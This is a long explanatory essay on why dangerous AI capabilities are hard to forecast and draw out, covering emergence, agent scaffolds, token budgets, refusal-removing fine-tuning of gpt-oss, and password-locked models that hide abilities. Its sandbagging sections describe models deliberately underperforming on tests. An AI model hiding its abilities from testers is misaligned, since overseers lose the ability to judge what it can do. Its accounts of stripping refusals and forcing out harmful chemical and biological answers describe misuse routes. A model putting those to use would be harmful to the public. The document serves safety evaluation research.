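When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting errors instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden jump in performance disappeared. They also gave the models many more problems and found that, even under all-or-nothing scoring, the small models did slightly better than chance, which earlier tests had been too short to show. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

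Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported the finding under the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which went well beyond the evidence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that small models improved on a finer measure while their scores were still at chance, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

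### Jumps that remain under a finer score

Later studies found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Many of these studies use loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test in which partly trained models answered two large sets of exam questions and were scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer. The scores still began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain point.

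Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The two groups were still visible when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

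A company that trains one large model per generation sees only one outcome of this random process each time. One model may fail and the next succeed, which looks like a jump in capability even though the probability of success has hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between successful and failed runs when they partly reset Qwen2.5, a real language model, and retrained it 80 times. At half a billion parameters, only some runs relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, with the same training data, all of them did.

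Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed 50 small models through training. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The timing of the jump varied randomly between runs, but larger models reached it earlier on average and failed less often. The jump came from a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier version, the earlier version immediately gained most of the ability.

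The largest model in that study had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were about as simple as a language task can be. A dangerous task draws on many such skills. If models acquire them at different times, performance on the full task could still rise fairly smoothly.

### A task with thirty steps

Suppose a task needs 30 correct steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p to the power 30.

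| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | about 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 4% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 21% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 74% | about 69 steps |

If a model must get 30 independent steps right to complete a task, raising its accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its chance of success from about 4 percent to 74 percent. If a policy sets its threshold at a 10 percent chance of success, the model crosses it at a step accuracy of about 0.926. Testers could easily miss that the model is approaching the threshold, because at a step accuracy of 0.90 it has a 42 percent chance of failing all of 20 trials.

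The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The task length at which a model has even odds of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which grows very fast as p approaches 1. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can finish is multiplying.

Real models do not fit the formula exactly, because p changes during the task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. This required no planning or outside knowledge. The best ordinary model tested was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 steps, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than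 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best model completed 432.

Models can also recover from mistakes. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a second, independent try at every step it fails raises its accuracy per step to 99 percent and its chance of finishing 30 steps from 4 to 74 percent. A person or program that spots the failed steps could tell the model when to retry, so this jump would require no further training.

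The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an average gain of six steps separated an Anthropic model that never finished from one that sometimes did. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and finished in none of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

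If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of the time, and one averaging 22 steps about 46 percent. Both models finished less often, which suggests that a few hard steps stopped most attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, though. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

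### Why smooth steps do not settle the policy question

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer score. For a safety policy, the answer depends on how the harm comes about. Someone who completes 27 of the 30 steps in making a weapon has no weapon, so the danger follows the whole-task column of the table and jumps even if the model's skill at each step improves smoothly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly wrote in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that most interests policymakers may be discontinuous by nature.

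Other harms build up gradually. A fraudster who sends a million messages does more damage each time the messages become slightly more convincing, so an average score measures the danger fairly well. A model that can complete only some of the steps in a task can also be dangerous when the user is an expert who can do the rest alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful to a developer, because it shows where to look for early signs of a new capability. Suppose that each new model halves the error rate per step, from 20 percent to 10, 5 and 2.5. The chance of completing a 30-step task then rises from 0.1 percent to 4, 21 and 47. A developer that tracked only completed tasks would see almost no successes from the first two models and might be surprised by the third. If it had tracked the steps, it could have predicted after the second model that the third would pass a 10 percent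 threshold. But it would have had to know roughly how many steps the task has and believe that the error rate would keep halving.

### How well early signals have predicted

In AISI's simulation, step scores gave some warning, since Opus 4.6 was completing half of the attack before any model finished it. But testers could not predict from the average step score alone when a model would finish, because that depended on which steps were hard. When nobody can safely run a task from start to finish, testers also have to decide what the steps are, and they may leave out one that matters.

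Researchers can forecast loss fairly well before a large training run, but it is hard to predict abilities from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed loss in a smooth, predictable way on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse as models grew. The pattern for a task could also change with the details of the experiment. For example, scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another.

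Loss works better for comparing models than for forecasting. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer could use this to tell when a new model has caught up with one already tested. The developer would learn much less about a model that has a lower loss than any before it or was trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues add that small errors compound when loss is forecast from small models.

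Snell and colleagues found that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt may begin to do it after fine-tuning, which is further training on that task. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models began to do it. They measured how strong a model had to be to begin doing the task at each amount of data, then extended the trend down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only versions of a small model that scored at or near chance, they estimated where larger models would begin to improve on four standard tests.

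Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method worked for predicting models trained with up to about four times as much compute on two of the tests, and about twice as much on the other two. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles roughly every nine months. At that pace, four times the compute gives about 18 months of notice and twice gives about nine, and faster growth would shorten both. Snell and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. They also tried the method on a hard programming test that no available model in the series could do. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no model that large to check it against.

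A more experimental approach is to watch for changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seed. To continue a repeated passage, such a model first needs a component that looks back at the previous token. This component formed about 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 percent of the run. Loss provided only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to 20 new runs with changed settings. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them.

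The same study shows that such a monitor could raise false alarms. Howe built models that could never gain the ability and trained ten of them on an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. The component formed in all ten, so a monitor that watched only for it would have raised a false alarm each time. Requiring a second sign eliminated these false alarms. Howe limits the result to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know. A developer would have to find a precursor for each dangerous ability before using the method.

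The simplest forecast extends the trend in published scores. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and general ratings of models to forecast that, in January 2026, the best-equipped agents would solve 66 percent of Cybench, a set of professional-level cybersecurity exercises. When they tested the method on past data from other tests, it was typically off by about ten percentage points. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they left out the gains from letting a model compute for longer on each problem.

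### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend

Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many tests. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its cybersecurity skills, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests.

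Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one scale, much as it did for its general index. Most of the tests measure exploit-building, or making use of a known software weakness. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months). Taken at face value, the central estimate means a developer relying on the trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026 but got it in April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5). Epoch AI found it less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses, since earlier models were already good at that.

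The sceptics had some evidence. Some of the published tests used Anthropic's earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, and Epoch AI could measure the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models partly because other researchers had since released harder tests. The 7-month estimate depends heavily on a few tests with big jumps, and the trend behind it covers little more than a year, so its wide interval deserves as much attention as the estimate.

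Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought the model mostly reflected continuous progress. Scores on Cybench had risen from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months, and Alexander noted that anyone can make steady progress look sudden by choosing a test whose tasks are all equally difficult. Mowshowitz replied that tasks at one level of difficulty are sometimes the ones that matter, and he thought the underlying improvement was unusually large. Epoch AI's scale gives some support to this second point. It combines tests of varying difficulty, which should reduce the effect Alexander described, and the model still scored above the trend.

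### What caused the jump

Claw Times quoted Anthropic as saying, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The company attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Mowshowitz put more weight on the model's size. Mythos Preview was larger than Opus, and he thought Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully.

Beren Millidge, who works on training models, suspected that Anthropic had trained the model directly on cybersecurity tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the result, as it can for much of cybersecurity. Millidge argued that larger models usually bring broad but modest gains, while sharp gains in one area, such as those in competition mathematics and programming the year before, usually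 come from this kind of targeted training. He thought the model's scores fit this pattern, with huge gains in cybersecurity, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. He called the argument highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

Millidge's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, although the word "explicitly" leaves some room, since training on general programming tasks could have included related skills. The uneven scores are consistent with both explanations. An exploit takes many dependent steps, so a general improvement in reliability would raise success at exploit-building much more than success on short questions, as in the table above. Targeted training would produce the same pattern. Anthropic's training records could settle the matter, but outsiders do not have them. Outsiders can, however, check Millidge's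 prediction that existing open models, which anyone can download and retrain, could reach a similar level within about a year with the right training.

The cause of a jump affects how developers can anticipate the next one. If Millidge is right, a developer can add a dangerous skill late in training without building a larger model, and forecasts based on size or loss would not predict it, though the developer would at least know which skills it had chosen to train. If Anthropic is right, a model can gain a skill that nobody intended to train, and the developer has to test for it to find out. Either way, the gap between the early version of Mythos Preview and the one Anthropic gave its partners shows that a developer can test a model partway through development, find nothing unusual, and be wrong about the finished model.

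## Capabilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers can miss an ability even in a finished model. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Google's Project Zero then ran the same model with better supporting software. It exploited 71 percent on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses the case to show how far a score can fall short of a model's ability. If a policy had depended on the first score, the detection lag would have lasted until somebody improved the supporting software, however often the developer repeated the original test.

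### Lower and upper bounds

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only reflect chance or a poor test set-up. Running more trials reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. After 300 independent failures in a row, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time in that set-up, but they still don't know how it would do with a different prompt or an extra tool.

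A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound, a level the model cannot exceed whatever anyone does with it, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything the model can do. A model that has most of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the missing ones from material in its prompt.

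*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a test of translating French words. The definition leaves out what fine-tuning could add, so it suits a model that people can use only through the developer's service. If people can download and retrain the model, a policy also has to account for abilities that fine-tuning could add.

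A score also means little unless the testers explain how they got it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities that omits this explanation is a claim about a testing configuration.

### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with a new tool, and a model without the tool would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

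One of Davidson and colleagues' fourteen examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken an estimated 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much computing as the model's original training.

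| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
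| Software that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues took the results from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Each estimate applies only to the tests named, since giving a model a calculator does not improve its chemistry. Multiplying the gains together could overstate their combined effect, because two methods may correct the same mistakes. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers now get some of these gains without extra effort. The costs still matter for policy because few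 organisations can train a leading model, but many can afford to improve one.

### How much the agent software matters

A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent. It carries out each action the model outputs, such as running a command, then gives the model the result and prompts it for the next action. In March 2024 METR published an early measurement of how much scaffolds and further training add to a model's capabilities. It ran versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including repairing a misconfigured server, building a small website and answering research questions.

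With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30 percent. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then tried to raise the score further with its own changes. It added tools and better prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, from which a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose to 38 percent, but the error margin was 6 points either way, so the improvement could have been chance.

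METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the first gain, and it lacked the full access to GPT-4 that might have made the second gain larger.

Other teams found much larger gains on models that had already had such training. InterCode-CTF is a cybersecurity benchmark made up of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that published scores for GPT-4o on the benchmark went no higher than 40 percent until another team spent five weeks on the problem and reached 92 percent with the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set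 of real software bugs, Pimpale and colleagues reported scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33 percent with little elicitation and 62 percent with a lot.

Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Five models attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, using three scaffolds and making three attempts per question with each. The first scaffold was a plain loop of acting and observing, the second had the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions.

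The 28-point gap leaves out attempts affected by a software fault that mostly hurt the two elaborate scaffolds. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the others, which may account for part of the gap. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which few attackers would do.

METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better on its time-horizon measure in Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding products built for them, than in METR's own standard scaffolds.

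These results are compatible if most of the large gains come from removing a specific obstacle. METR had spent years improving its scaffolds, so there was probably little left to fix, but an untuned scaffold can easily contain a serious defect. In METR's 2024 experiment, two popular ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one.

Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, saw the same thing in two contests they ran in March 2025. The first offered $7,500 in prizes and had 20 challenges, chosen because they expected an agent of their own to solve them about half the time. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four teams had worked on its agent for about 500 hours and another for 17. Palisade's own entry, also among the four, was just Claude Code with a suitable prompt. In the second contest, the same Palisade entry solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the 500-hour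 agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade's software could not do properly. Anyone who saw only Palisade's score would have underestimated what AI agents could do at the time, though the contests do not cleanly measure the elicitation gap because Petrov and Volkov did not separate the effect of the software from that of the underlying model.

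### Larger budgets at run time

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, counting both what it reads and what it writes. In METR's 2024 experiments the limit was 500,000, and the agents had stopped improving by the time they reached it. Models released since November 2025 can benefit from far more, at least in cybersecurity. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt in work with the security firm Irregular, described in its March 2026 report *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, a tool condensed it so the model could continue. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

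Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so each adds about 5.4 points. If a policy set its threshold at a 10 percent chance of success, this model would be below it at 2 million tokens and above it at 4 million.

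A tight token limit affects long tasks most. A later AISI report, *More compute, more capability*, compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person 20 hours, when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

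A small token budget therefore shortens the measured time horizon. AISI used a stricter version of the measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Over the previous year, the trend was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A developer that tested only at 2.5 million tokens would underrate its current model and expect the next threshold crossing later than it would happen.

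The pattern does not hold for every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study behind much of this work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public tests and let them submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose beyond the usual budget.

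| Test | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
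| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two gains in software work were small partly because the budgets were already large and were less than doubled. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain, though another scaffold might still have helped. The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

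In half of the attempts, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. This nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Whether a safety test should include such feedback depends on the danger. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step has failed. McFadyen and colleagues also gave full credit if any of a model's answers was right, even when the model had no feedback to identify it, although a real user would still have to pick out the right answer.

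Testers can sometimes tell whether they have given a model enough tokens, because a score that is still rising at the token limit understates what the model can do. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated attack, the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version levelled off before that point, at a high but not perfect average score. But a flat curve, which the agents in METR's 2024 experiment also had, only rules out gains from more tokens in the same scaffold.

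Price is not yet a serious obstacle. AISI paid about $10 on average per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its main cybersecurity set would cost about $3,500 per model. Budgets of a billion tokens, which Epoch AI has given a model to rebuild existing programs from scratch, would cost much more.

### What fine-tuning adds

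Fine-tuning can remove obstacles that changing the scaffold cannot, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing, then trained it further on biology problems with a web browser and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises.

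In biology, the scores rose substantially. Experts score about 20 percent on a test of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version did better than the experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, it seldom benefited from the browser, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early or managing its time badly. No other method the researchers tried there added more than four points.

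The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have drawn out the model's full ability, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, the fine-tuned model's scores were a much better measure of the relevant ability than the refusing model's score of zero.

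### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Testers can't measure how much of an ordinary model's ability a method has drawn out, because nobody knows the most the model can do. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability they know a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

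On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden ability on others. Poor examples worked less well, however many the researchers used, though reinforcement learning could often recover the rest if someone could recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues expected hidden ability to be harder to recover when a model is better than any person at a task, since nobody could write the good examples.

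*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods for drawing out models' hidden abilities. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning worked best. Prompting also recovered hidden abilities in some cases, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which makes a fixed change to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed.

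Le and colleagues found that earlier attempts at steering had failed largely because of how people did them. They located the internal quantity that differs when a model is hiding its ability, and set it to the value it has when the model answers properly. As they changed it gradually, accuracy stayed low and then jumped, so too small a change would have revealed nothing. On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance in eleven models. It also worked on two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but recovered only 44 percent in a third. It failed against another kind of lock, which keeps diverting the model's internal activity as it runs.

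The method needs a few examples of the model answering properly, which the researchers got from the password-locked models by using the password. A tester who has never seen the ability would have to get them some other way. However, Le and colleagues found that examples from school science could unlock hidden answers about hazardous subjects, so a tester might be able to start with a harmless topic.

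A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, and these experiments are partly meant to prepare for that. They were small-scale, using models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers installed the locks themselves. Fine-tuning may work less well on an ability that is hard to elicit for some other reason.

### When testers can stand in for attackers

A developer worried about misuse needs to know what an attacker could get its model to do, not everything the model could do. If testers with more skill, money and access than any likely attacker have tried hard and failed to draw out a dangerous capability, attackers will probably fail too. The testers' lower bound on the model's ability then also serves as a rough upper bound on the danger from misuse.

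Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle. Developers can have advantages over attackers, including versions of the model that do not refuse, the ability to fine-tune it, and tools that nobody else has. A team of full-time specialists should be able to outdo an amateur but may not outdo a government, whose abilities outsiders can only guess at because much of the information is secret. Despite the developers' advantages, Barnett and Thiergart thought that testing in 2024 was very unlikely to meet the standard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

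At least one developer has written the principle into its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that requires elicitation effort to be proportional to the resources of expected attackers. The assessors gave it 75 percent on this point and asked for more detail about those resources. Without that detail, nobody outside the company can check whether the testers had the advantage.

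Testers also want a reliable success rate, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would pay $200 on average for each success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional capture-the-flag exercises. They considered that feasible for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A developer can therefore learn little from a low score until it has decided which attack it is worried about.

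The argument's biggest weakness is that test results can go out of date. A test compares the testers' methods with those available to attackers at that moment, and people keep inventing better ones. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can also afford amounts of it that only testers could before. In effect, an old model can cross a threshold without any new training. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again whenever a better method appears and add safeguards or withdraw it. This requires someone to keep testing old models, and users may still find the method first. After the developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, the developer can still discover its mistake but can no longer withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues recommended allowing for later improvements by starting protective measures at a capability level below the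 one that looks dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart see a further limit that better testers would not remove. Comparing testers with human attackers accounts only for abilities that people know how to draw out, but a model acting against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

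## Capabilities found by users after release

Users often discover abilities that a developer's testers missed. They make far more attempts than the testers did, and some have expertise that no tester had or goals that no tester thought of. In September 2026, for example, people, some of whom knew very little about code-breaking, began using new AI models to read coded messages that had gone unread for decades or centuries.

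### How long a rare ability can stay hidden

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

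If a model succeeds at a task about once in 100,000 attempts, a developer that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the ability, while users who make a million attempts will almost certainly see it. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's long cybersecurity runs, those attempts would cost $3 million for a single task.

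Only attempts at a task can reveal that a model is capable of it, and most people use a model for other things. Suppose a popular model handles a billion requests a day, one in a million is an attempt at the task, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. Users then make 1,000 attempts a day, and the first success takes 100 days on average. Someone also has to notice the success and report it. If only one success in ten reaches the developer, the average wait for the first report is 1,000 days.

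The formula assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but users differ. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that everyone has the same tiny chance, or that one user in 50,000 knows a way of asking that works half the time while everyone else always fails. Users who know such a method can keep using it, but a test team that doesn't know it will keep failing even after a million attempts.

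### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict from a small test what a model would do in much wider use. A prompt that has failed every time so far may still work occasionally, so they estimated each prompt's elicitation probability (the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question) rather than recording only whether the prompt worked. To save money, they usually calculated this from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of one particular harmful answer.

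Much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit the behavior, and a larger set of prompts will usually include a more effective one. Jones and colleagues converted each prompt's probability p of eliciting the behavior into a score, −ln(−ln p). They took the ten highest scores in the test, fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity, and extended the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line.

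In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the best prompt's probability by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithms, without their minus signs, are 6 and 4, so the factor is two-thirds. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have a logarithm of about 2.67, so it should work once in about 460 tries. The best of 100,000 should work once in about 60. A developer that had run only the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no successes, but could still forecast that they would appear with many more prompts.

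To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 would work on two Claude models, both before and after safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error, measured in logarithms, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. It underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the highest scores.

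In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or term. They correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. They also found that someone who tried enough different prompts could almost certainly get harmful information, even if no single prompt worked regularly.

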